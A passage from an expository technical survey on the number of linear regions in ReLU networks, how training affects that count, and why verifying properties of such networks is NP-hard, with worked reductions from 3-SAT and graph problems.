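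### Folding a space with more inputs

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes the effect of depth as folding. The function T folds the unit interval at its midpoint and stretches the result back to full length. The next layer then acts on both halves at once, just as a hole punched through folded paper appears on both sides of the fold.

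With two inputs, the simplest fold takes absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), four neurons can turn (x₁, x₂) into (|x₁|, |x₂|), which lays all four quadrants of the plane on top of one another. The seven-neuron network contains such a fold, which is why one neuron, k1, produced all four sides of the rectangle.

More neurons allow more folds per layer. The sum

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) − …

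with p terms zigzags between 0 and 1, and folds p intervals of length 1 onto a single one. A layer of n neurons with d inputs can give each input p = n/d of them, rounded down. It then folds pᵈ boxes onto one box, and the next layer can fold that box again. The last hidden layer cuts the folded box with n hyperplanes in general position, and every cut appears in all the boxes. For L hidden layers of n neurons each, where n is at least d, the maximum is therefore at least

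(n/d, rounded down)^(d(L − 1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)].

The result for one layer gives an upper bound for deeper networks. Within each region of the earlier layers, a neuron in the next layer switches on or off where one affine function is zero, so it adds at most one hyperplane. The layer therefore cuts the region into at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) parts. With L hidden layers, the total number of regions is at most this sum to the power L, which is of order n^(Ld) when d and L are fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound as n^((ℓ − 1)d), because its ℓ layers include the output layer.

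For two inputs and four hidden layers of ten neurons, the folding construction gives 25³ × 56 = 875,000 regions, and the upper bound is 56⁴ = 9,834,496. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) adds one more fold per input in each layer, provided that every layer is at least three times as wide as the input. This raises the lower bound to 36³ × 56 = 2,612,736. For a single input and at least three neurons per layer, the paper gives the exact maximum, which is the product of (n + 1) over all layers, where n is the number of neurons in each layer.

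Their upper bound also shows that depth doesn't always help. The table uses their results to compare two arrangements of 40 neurons.

| Inputs | One layer of 40: maximum | Four layers of ten: maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 14,641 |
| 2 | 821 | between 2,612,736 and 9,834,496 |
| 40 or more | about 1,100 billion | at most 217 billion |

With many inputs, a single layer can have more linear pieces than a deeper network with the same number of neurons, because neurons that are off discard information. If only three neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output there has at most three dimensions, and no later layer can restore the lost ones. If all of a layer's neurons are off, the later layers are constant in that region and cannot split it further. Serra and colleagues prove that a single layer has the larger maximum number of pieces whenever there are at least as many inputs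 as neurons in total, as is common for small networks that classify images.

Narrow layers limit the number of regions most when they come early in the network. A first layer with one neuron reduces the input to one number, so all the boundaries from later layers are parallel in the input space. Serra and Ramalingam (2018) note in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* that some arrangements of n ReLUs cannot produce 2ⁿ regions with any weights. The digit classifier from the first section has such an arrangement. By the bound of Serra and colleagues, at most 365 million of its roughly 1,074 million on/off combinations have regions that are not flat.

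### Exponential in what?

Schlüter and Nolte write that, by a variety of measures, the semantic complexity of neural networks "grows exponentially with their training parameters". They cite three works, and the one on linear regions is by Montúfar and colleagues. For linear regions, whether the statement is true depends on where in the network the new parameters are added.

The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters if the added parameters go into new layers of the same width. For example, each further layer of the sawtooth network adds six parameters and doubles the number of pieces. Montúfar and colleagues divide their bounds by the number of parameters and conclude that the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with the parameters for deep networks but only polynomially for shallow ones.

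If parameters are added by widening the layers, with depth and the number of inputs fixed, the maximum number of linear regions grows polynomially rather than exponentially. With two inputs and four hidden layers of width n, the upper bound grows as n⁸ while the number of parameters grows as n², so 16 times as many parameters raise the bound by a factor of about 65,000.

Adding inputs is a case in between. A network with n inputs, one hidden layer of n neurons and one output has (n + 1)² parameters and up to 2ⁿ regions. The maximum is therefore exponential in about the square root of the number of parameters. With 10,201 parameters, for example, it is 2¹⁰⁰.

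The sawtooth is built from copies of one function, so a recurrent network can store that function's weights once and apply them repeatedly. Telgarsky gives such a network, which uses the same few parameters however many pieces it produces. If layers may share weights, therefore, no formula in the number of parameters alone can limit the number of pieces.

The number of neurons is a better measure. The ceiling of 2ᴺ activation patterns for N neurons holds with or without shared weights, provided we count a neuron each time the network applies it. In many architectures, the maximum number of linear pieces comes reasonably close to that ceiling. Serra and colleagues show that for layers of equal width n and at least n/3 inputs, the maximum grows at least as fast as 2^(2N/3). A network with 784 inputs meets the condition if its layers have no more than 2,352 neurons each. So for image classifiers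 of this kind, the maximum is exponential in the number of neurons.

### Holes and components

The claim's second source, *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers* (Bianchini and Scarselli, 2014), measures the shape of the set of inputs that a classifier accepts. An input is accepted if the classifier's output is zero or more. The measure is the sum of the set's Betti numbers, which count its separate components and its holes of each dimension. In the plane, a set shaped like the letter I has one component and no holes, so its sum is 1. The letter D has one hole and a sum of 2, and B has two holes and a sum of 3.

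They prove that for a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons with arctangent activation, the sum is at most of order (d + h)^(d + 2), which is polynomial in h when d is fixed. For deep networks, they show that the sum can grow exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Their examples have two neurons per layer, so the growth again comes from depth.

These results only partly support the claim by Schlüter and Nolte. They concern hidden neurons, not parameters, and the exponential growth is possible but not inevitable. They also cover arctangent, hyperbolic tangent, polynomial and other sigmoid activations, but not ReLU, and Bianchini and Scarselli do not prove the polynomial bound for one layer of hyperbolic tangents. In *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets*, Gharesifard (2026) derives bounds on the Betti numbers that depend only on the architecture, not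 the weights, but again for a class of smooth activation functions.

The sawtooth is an example of exponential growth in ReLU networks. A classifier that accepts inputs where the 20-fold sawtooth is at least 1/2 accepts one interval around each peak, 524,288 separate intervals in all.

A function with many linear regions can still give a classifier whose accepted inputs form a simple shape. The function max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, xₙ) from the first section has 2ⁿ regions. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when this sum is at least 1. Raising every coordinate by the same amount never lowers the sum, so we can slide any part of the accepted set, without leaving it, into the set where all coordinates are above 1. That set is convex, so the accepted set is in one piece and has no holes. With n = 300, the function has 2³⁰⁰ linear regions, but the accepted set has a Betti sum of 1.

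### Steepness

The claim's remaining source is Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. It limits how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. A classifier with a small constant, and a clear margin between its highest score and the others, will not change its answer after a slight change to the input.

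Fazlyab and colleagues present a method for computing upper bounds on this constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the method the same way. Between any two points, the ReLU function has an average slope of at least 0 and at most 1. Fazlyab and colleagues write this fact as a quadratic inequality for each neuron, then use semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, to find the smallest bound that follows from the inequalities. The method does not list activation patterns. One version took about 12 minutes on a network with 50,000 hidden neurons, split into blocks of five layers.

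The main text of the paper has no theorem on how the constant grows with the number of parameters. The nearest result is an older, cruder upper bound that the researchers use for comparison, the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. (The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) This bound doubles with each layer if every layer has norm 2, but it does not grow if the norms are 1 or less. In networks with five hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues found that the true constants were very close to a much lower figure, the norm of the product of the matrices, which is the constant the network would have without ReLUs.

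No general law can relate a network's Lipschitz constant to its number of parameters unless the size of the weights is limited. The function f(x) = wx has one parameter, and its Lipschitz constant is |w|, which can be arbitrarily large. The constant is also largely independent of the number of linear pieces. A stack of 20 layers that each double their input has a constant of 2²⁰ but only one piece. The sum of 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ pieces, but its constant is √300, or about 17.

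In the sawtooth, on the other hand, the pieces depend on steepness. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 2ᵏ after k copies, since each copy has to stretch the folded interval back to full length before the next can fold it. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) considers what happens without the stretching. Multiply T by a constant a of at most 1/2, and its values never exceed 1/2. The next copy then uses only its rising half and multiplies its input by 2a. After L copies, the result is

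a(2a)^(L − 1) · T(x),

a single flattened tooth with two pieces. The architecture still has 40 neurons and 121 parameters, but over a million pieces have become two. The paper proves more generally that the advantage of depth in representing the sawtooth disappears if we measure a network's size by the norm of its weights and not by its number of neurons.

Reaching the maximum therefore requires suitable weights, but they need not be exact. Montúfar and colleagues point out that each linear region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights removes none of them. If we draw the weights at random from a bounded range that includes a suitable choice, the probability of getting at least as many regions is nonzero, though possibly very small.

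## How many pieces trained networks have

Networks with close to the maximum number of pieces have weights chosen for that purpose. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, which usually produces networks with far fewer pieces than their architecture allows. This is the main objection to the premise that the number of distinct behaviours in a network grows exponentially.

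### Random weights

The objection rests mainly on a theorem by Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, about the average number of activation regions in a network with random weights. For N neurons, d inputs and any large enough cube in the input space, they prove that the average number of regions in the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

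(TN)ᵈ / d!  if N ≥ d, and 2ᴺ if N ≤ d.

The constant T depends on two limits that the theorem assumes, one on how steeply each neuron's weighted sum changes with the input and one on how closely the random biases cluster around any one value. The theorem also assumes that no neurons share weights, so it does not cover convolutional networks, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

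The depth of the network does not appear in the formula, and with a single input it is easy to see why. Suppose a neuron is on when g(x) > b, where g(x) is its weighted sum and b is a random threshold. As x moves along an interval, a new region can begin only where some neuron switches, so the number of regions is at most one plus the total number of switches. The average number of times g(x) crosses b is

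∫ |g′(x)| ρ(g(x)) dx,

where ρ is the probability density of b. If the slope of g never exceeds G and the density never exceeds B, the integral is at most GB per unit of length. A neuron in the tenth layer therefore adds no more regions, on average, than this limit allows for a neuron in the first. The total grows in proportion to N instead of doubling with each layer.

Telgarsky's sawtooth avoids this limit because its slope doubles with each copy. More generally, a neuron can switch many times only if its sum varies over a very large range, or if its threshold lies exactly where many small swings overlap. Hanin and Rolnick consider both unlikely at the start of training and hard for training to produce. In their companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network,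 and the number of pieces fell sharply.

For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where d is more than one, they estimate that the average number of regions in the whole input space is at most about Nᵈ/d!. When N is much larger than d, this is close to C(N, 0) + … + C(N, d), the number of regions for a single layer of N neurons in general position. They argue informally that a neuron in a late layer cuts the existing regions about as often as one in the first layer. If so, a typical deep network would have about as many regions as a shallow one with the same number of neurons.

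For a network with 300 neurons that reads five sensor values, the estimate is 300⁵/5!, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, whereas 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Much of the difference comes from having only five inputs. If the neurons form three layers of 100, the worst-case bound from the previous section is 5 × 10²³, far below the number of combinations, but the estimate is 25 trillion times smaller still. A program that handled a thousand regions a second could list all 20 billion in less than eight months, and doubling the number of neurons would multiply the work by 32.

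### Before, during and after training

The theorem allows the weights to depend on one another, as they do after training. But Hanin and Rolnick point out that the two limits behind T are not guaranteed to stay small as the weights change, so they measured what happens.

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. Because a plane has two dimensions, the estimate is N²/2, and the counts started close to it. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the count fell slightly and then recovered, with no exponential growth. They also counted regions along lines through the origin and one training image, where the number stayed close to N throughout training.

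Recognising digits may not require many regions, so they also tried tasks for which more regions should help. They trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. The estimate for this network is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the worst-case bound is 529³, about 148 million. The count rose with the number of points, but only to a small multiple of its starting value, whatever the learning rate. The network essentially failed to learn the largest set of points.

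Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, repeated this kind of experiment with the same architecture and up to 50,000 epochs. They counted every region in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and averaged over five runs:

| Random points to memorise | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
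| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The starting counts are lower than 4,608 at least partly because they cover only the square, while the estimate covers the whole plane. Even the largest count in the table is about 0.003% of the worst-case bound. The low count of 41 regions in the last row reflects failed training, since that network had no useful boundary between the two labels. The count also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, replacing the optimiser raised the count after 10,000 epochs from 452 to 962.

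Qi and colleagues also measured how many neurons a network needs to learn a function with a given number of pieces. They trained networks with three layers of equal size, and up to 192 neurons in total, on functions of one variable. By their theorem, a function with 16 pieces needs at least five neurons, but the smallest network that learned it to within 0.02 had 144. No network learned a function with 24 pieces, for which the theorem's minimum is six neurons. Training therefore failed to find functions with far fewer pieces than these architectures can represent.

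### Hundreds of inputs

These experiments used networks with two or three inputs, or counted pieces only along lines and planes through a larger input space. The estimate allows far more pieces for networks that take whole images as input, because its exponent contains d, the number of inputs.

For a network with 784 inputs and at most 784 neurons, the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ per unit of volume, which rules out none of the on/off combinations. With twice as many neurons as inputs, the sum C(2d, 0) + … + C(2d, d) is still a little more than half of 2²ᵈ, because the binomial coefficients are symmetric. A network for MNIST images therefore needs more than 1,568 neurons before the estimate excludes half of the combinations. For 10,000 neurons, Nᵈ/d! is about 10¹²⁰⁵, which is far below the 10³⁰¹⁰ combinations but still too many to list.

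Networks often do have this many regions, although an upper bound alone does not prove it. If a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons and its hyperplanes are in general position, every on/off combination of its neurons occurs for some input. Random weights satisfy the general-position condition with probability 1, and a trained network would normally still satisfy it. A first layer with 784 inputs and 300 neurons then has 2³⁰⁰ activation regions, regardless of the later layers.

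Many of these regions may contain only inputs with impossible pixel values, such as a negative brightness, so far fewer may contain possible images. But an analysis of all inputs has to cover every region. Hanin and Rolnick's objection is therefore strong for networks with a handful of inputs and weak for image classifiers, unless the analysis covers only a small part of the input space.

### Counting regions in trained networks

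Counting the regions in a plane exactly is straightforward. Hanin and Rolnick keep a list of polygons, each with the affine functions that apply on it, and add the neurons one at a time. If a new neuron's sum has the same sign at all corners of a polygon, the polygon stays whole. Otherwise the neuron cuts it in two. The procedure also works in three or more dimensions, but it slows down as the number of regions grows.

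Qi and colleagues count regions by starting from one, crossing each of its boundaries into the neighbouring regions, and continuing until they find no new ones. With three inputs, their 96-neuron network had about 12,657 regions in a cube before training. After 100 epochs of training on randomly labelled points, it had 12,209 regions with 10,000 points and 6,163 with 100,000. Exact counting took much more computation in three dimensions than in two, so they limited the experiment.

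Counting regions over all 784 inputs of an MNIST network requires another approach. Serra and colleagues describe the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each neuron has one such variable, which represents whether it is off or on, so each activation pattern corresponds to a solution, and a solver can list the solutions. They used this method to count regions in networks with 22 hidden ReLUs and 10 output ReLUs, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

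Serra and Ramalingam estimate the number of patterns without listing them. Their method picks a few neurons at random and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be on. Each such condition removes roughly half of the remaining patterns, and the method adds conditions until the solver finds no pattern that meets them all. If some pattern usually survives r conditions, the network probably has more than 2ʳ⁻¹ patterns. Repeating this enough times gives a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 95%. On networks with many regions, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting and gave results of a similar order of magnitude.

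They also lowered the worst-case bound by using the trained weights to identify neurons that cannot switch. This closed 98% of the gap between the bound and the true count when the second hidden layer had only one neuron, but none of it when the 22 hidden neurons formed two layers of eleven.

For larger networks, researchers have mostly counted regions along lines. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) counted regions in two image classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18, by repeatedly computing the distance to the next region boundary and stepping across it. They followed 1,024 short paths that connect a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. Depending on the network and the training data, between 79% and 100% of these paths crossed more regions after training than before. This shows that training does not generally reduce the count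 near the data, which is consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the count changes by small factors.

### How regions move during training

A total count also doesn't show where the regions are. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the number of neurons that switch within a small neighbourhood of a data point. In most of their experiments, this number first fell, then rose until the network fitted its training data, and much later fell again. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) had found the early fall and the rise.

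As the number of regions near the data points fell late in training, the regions there grew larger, while many small regions gathered around the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Humayun and colleagues call this "region migration". They saw it in exact plots of a two-dimensional slice through three MNIST training images.

In one of their MNIST networks, with four layers of 200 neurons, the late fall began after about 10,000 training steps. Hanin and Rolnick trained on MNIST for 20 epochs, or roughly 9,400 steps, so their runs may have ended before this phase.

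Migration both helps and hinders symbolic execution. A single path condition covers more of the space around a typical image, so following that image's path gives more information. But many safety questions are about whether a small change can push an image across the decision boundary, where the paths are most crowded.

Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values in each layer, weakened or removed the migration. The local count kept rising in a ResNet18 trained with batch normalisation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Humayun and colleagues say they cannot explain why the migration comes so late.

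Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, offer part of an explanation. They add small random noise to the biases and define local complexity as the average density of region boundaries near the data. They prove that networks whose hidden layers compress the data into few dimensions have lower local complexity. They also derive upper limits on it from the ranks of the weight matrices and from the representation cost, which measures how large the weights must be to compute the function. Training often favours small weights and low ranks, which could lower local complexity. In the experiments of Humayun and colleagues, however, weight decay, which penalises large weights, hastened the migration in some cases and delayed it in others.

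### What the count leaves out

Two neighbouring regions count separately even if their affine functions are almost the same. To measure how far a network's output along a line is from linear, Gamba and colleagues add up the differences between that output and a straight interpolation between its values at the two ends. On individual paths, this measure had little relation to the number of regions, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

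They also trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on photographs, with 20% of the labels wrong. The number of pieces rose steadily with width. The bending rose only until the networks were just wide enough to fit every label, and then fell, so wider networks beyond that point computed smoother functions despite having more pieces. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found considerable redundancy when it grouped the pieces of trained networks by similarity.

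A trained network can have more pieces than it needs, even for a very simple task. The continuous "exclusive or" that Schlüter and colleagues used to compare two networks has an exact solution with two pieces, |x − y|, which two neurons can compute as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). Their trained networks came close to the targets at the corners of the square but had more than two pieces. Schlüter and colleagues used a much larger architecture because they could not train any substantially smaller network to solve the task.

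They attribute much of the complexity of trained networks to noise from training, and hope to simplify the decision trees by removing it. They acknowledge that this is circular, because the simplified tree would be small enough to handle but they must build the full tree first.

Redundant pieces still add time to any analysis that visits each one. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes the number of regions as highly relevant to optimisation problems that contain a trained network. But if a thousand neighbouring pieces are nearly identical, a method that bounds the output on all of them at once loses little accuracy.

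A function with few pieces can also be hard to analyse. One can turn a logical formula over true-or-false variables into a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The weights can be chosen so that the output is positive only very close to an assignment that makes the formula true, and zero everywhere else. If exactly one assignment makes the formula true, the function has two linear pieces, although the neurons that check the formula may have many activation patterns. Finding the piece with positive output means solving the formula. Serra and Ramalingam cite a 1986 theorem by Valiant and Vazirani that formulas with a single solution are as hard to solve as those with many.

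## Why checking a property is hard in the worst case

Methods that visit every path slow down as the number of pieces in a network grows. A cleverer method might not need to visit them all. But for most properties of interest, no method can be fast on every network if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured. The proofs turn logical formulas into networks, so a fast way to verify the networks would also be a fast way to solve the formulas.

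### What NP-hardness means

The variables in these formulas are true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause joins literals with "or". An instance of the problem 3-SAT is a list of clauses with three literals each, such as

X₁ or not X₂ or X₃.

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, but checking any one of them takes little time.

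The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and most computer scientists believe none exists, which is equivalent to the conjecture P ≠ NP.

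We can prove that another problem is NP-hard with a reduction, which translates every 3-SAT formula, in polynomial time, into an instance of that problem with the same answer. A reduction shows that the problem as a whole is hard, but many of its instances may still be easy, like the sum of 300 ReLUs in the first section.

### Finding an input that breaks a property

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, with linear inequalities describing both sets. The question is whether any permitted input gives a forbidden output. For a digit classifier, the permitted inputs might be all images in which each pixel is within 0.01 of its value in a particular image of a 7. The forbidden outputs might be those in which the score for 1 is at least the score for 7.

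*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Half of the claim is that every violation has a short certificate, and the paper uses the violating input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that an input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so the certificate is short only if some violating input can be written briefly. Their expanded article, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves that such an input exists whenever there is a violation.

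An activation pattern also works as a certificate, with one bit per neuron. Given the pattern, a linear-programming solver can determine in polynomial time whether any permitted input on that path gives a forbidden output. For the digit classifier with thirty hidden neurons, the certificate is thirty bits long and takes one linear program to check. The difficulty is in finding the right path among a billion.

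The opposite task, proving that no violation exists, belongs to the class co-NP, in which only "no" answers must have short certificates. One counterexample refutes a claim of safety, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that such a claim is true.

### Turning clauses into neurons

The other half of the claim is that verification is NP-hard, which requires a reduction. Let each variable become an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A positive literal X has the value x, and a negated one has the value 1 − x. The obvious way to encode a clause is a single neuron that computes a penalty,

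ReLU(1 − the sum of the three literal values),

which is 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if at least one is true. An assignment then solves the formula exactly when all the penalties are zero.

But an input can be a fraction. If every input is 1/2, every literal has the value 1/2, each clause sums to 3/2, and all the penalties are 0. The network's output would then indicate a solution for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones. One remedy is to add neurons that penalise fractions. Stargalla and colleagues, for example, use four ReLUs per variable to compute a function that is 0 when the input is 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else.

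Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, solves the problem with four ReLUs per clause and no separate neurons for the variables. For the clause "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃" they are:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - 1/2)
h2 = max(0, 1/2 - x2)
h3 = max(0, x3 - 1/2)
h4 = max(0, (x1 - x2 + x3)/3)
clause = (2/3)*(h1 + h2 + h3) - h4
```

Each of the first three neurons tests one literal and computes ReLU(v − 1/2), where v is the literal's value. The fourth computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three values. It cancels the extra reward when more than one literal is true:

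| True literals | Reward from h1 to h3 | Subtracted by h4 | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The network's output is the sum over all clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is one third of the number of true clauses.

Fractions cannot do better. Suppose we round every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, with 1/2 going up to 1.

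- If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals had a value of at most 1/2 before. The first three neurons were off and the fourth can only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0.
- If a clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3, and it cannot have contributed more before. For v between 0 and 1, (2/3)·ReLU(v − 1/2) is never more than v/3, so the first three neurons together added at most L. The fourth subtracted at least L − 1/3, which left at most 1/3.

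Rounding therefore never lowers the output. For a formula with m clauses, of which every assignment leaves at least u unsatisfied, the largest output over all inputs between 0 and 1 is

(m − u) / 3.

The formula has a solution exactly when this maximum is m/3. So a verifier that could decide whether the output ever exceeds (m − 1/2)/3 could also decide whether the formula has a solution.

Three variables can form eight clauses that contain each variable once, one for each combination of negations. Any assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false. For example, setting all three variables to true violates only "not X₁ or not X₂ or not X₃". So u = 1, and the network's maximum is 7/3. At the point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), where the simpler encoding failed, the output is −4/3. If the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" is replaced with a second copy of another clause, setting all variables to false satisfies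 every clause, and the maximum rises to 8/3. Both networks have 32 ReLUs, but the property "the output never exceeds 5/2" holds only for the original.

To check that the maximum equals (m − u)/3, Soltanalian built networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs from 18 random formulas and computed their maxima with a mixed-integer solver. The results matched up to rounding error.

An example with three variables is easy to check because there are only eight assignments. Its network's 32 neurons switch between active and inactive at only 11 planes, so the network has at most 232 linear pieces. But a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, even though its network needs only 1,720 ReLUs.

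### Hardness without depth

These networks have a single hidden layer. Each neuron reads at most three inputs, and all weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. Sälzer and Lange had already proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one layer, very simple input and output sets, and only minimal requirements on the weights. The problem is therefore hard even without the repeated folding that gives deep networks their huge numbers of pieces.

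Soltanalian describes another reduction in a remark, using graphs instead of formulas. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them. Each point gets an input between 0 and 1, and the network computes the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLUs per edge. With the other inputs fixed, this sum is a convex function of any one input, so it is largest when that input is 0 or 1. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1, which divides the points into two groups, and the output is the number of edges between the groups. For a triangle, the maximum is 2. Finding this maximum for a general graph is MaxCut, a well-known NP-hard problem.

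The difficulty also depends on which property we check. We can prove in one line that this network's output is never below 0, because every term is an absolute value. Proving that the output never exceeds 1,000 may take exponential time.

### Networks with few inputs

Both reductions use one input per variable or point, which leaves some hope for networks with few inputs. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of pieces grows only as a power of the width. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists all the full-dimensional regions layer by layer and then solves a linear program in each, much as a full symbolic execution would if it dropped the thin paths. For d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and at most n neurons per layer, it takes time

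n^((ℓ − 1)d)

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write the network down. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the first factor is a billion for three inputs and 10³⁰ for ten.

Ideally, d would affect only a separate factor in the running time, as in 2ᵈ × n, which is about a million steps for d = 10 inputs and n = 1,000 neurons. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind exists if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under it, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the exponent could be halved.

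Their proof uses the value of each input to choose one of many points in a graph. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose points have k colours contains k points, one of each colour, with an edge between every two. The network has one input per colour, however many points there are. Every point gets its own number from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, in which no two pairs have the same sum. Setting the "red" input to 2, for example, chooses the red point numbered 2.

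The network adds up two kinds of narrow spikes, each of height 1 and made of three ReLUs. For each colour, there is a spike wherever the input equals the number of a point of that colour. For each pair of colours, there is a spike wherever the two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two points joined by an edge. For example, if the red point 2 and the green point 8 share an edge, a spike appears where the red and green inputs add up to 10, and no other pair of points has that sum. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if the required three points exist, and otherwise never exceeds 5.

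Each hidden neuron in this construction has only a few nonzero weights of moderate size, so the problem is still hard when weights are sparse and small. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard.

With unlimited depth, checking a property is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. Froese and colleagues write the numbers of the chosen variables as the digits of one large number, and the first layers of the network recover the digits one by one. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar idea for narrow networks. It encodes an assignment in the base-4 digits of a fraction, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Among these inputs, the network outputs 0 exactly for those whose assignment satisfies every clause.

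Low input dimension therefore helps only if the network is also shallow. When the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, checking a property takes polynomial time, but the exponent is the product of those two numbers.

### Equivalence, fairness, backdoors and faults

Many other questions about a network are at least as hard as finding a violation. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that checking robustness, in several senses, is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, extended the classification to properties that matter for security and fairness. The main results for ReLU networks are:

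| Property | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the answer stay the same under every small change to the input? | co-NP-complete |
| Equivalence | Do two networks compute the same function? | co-NP-complete |
| Non-interference | Is the output independent of the secret inputs? | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | Does raising a given input never lower the output? | co-NP-complete |
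| Counterfactual fairness | Does the prediction stay the same when a protected attribute changes? | co-NP-complete |
| Inversion resistance | Do all inputs with outputs in a given range lie close together? | co-NP-complete |
| Backdoor trigger | Is there a patch that forces one class on every image that carries it? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Parameter faults | Can small errors in the stored weights cause a forbidden output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

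One exception is checking whether two networks with a single hidden layer are equivalent, which Stargalla and colleagues prove can be done in polynomial time. With two hidden layers, they prove, the problem is co-NP-complete. To compare single-layer networks, they subtract one from the other and test whether the difference has a kink anywhere. Each neuron's kinks all lie on one hyperplane in such networks, so they only need to check whether the neurons that share each hyperplane cancel out.

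Non-interference reduces to equivalence. The check is whether two copies of the network that share the public inputs but have separate secret inputs always agree. Schlüter answered the question of counterfactual fairness for the census network described in the second section.

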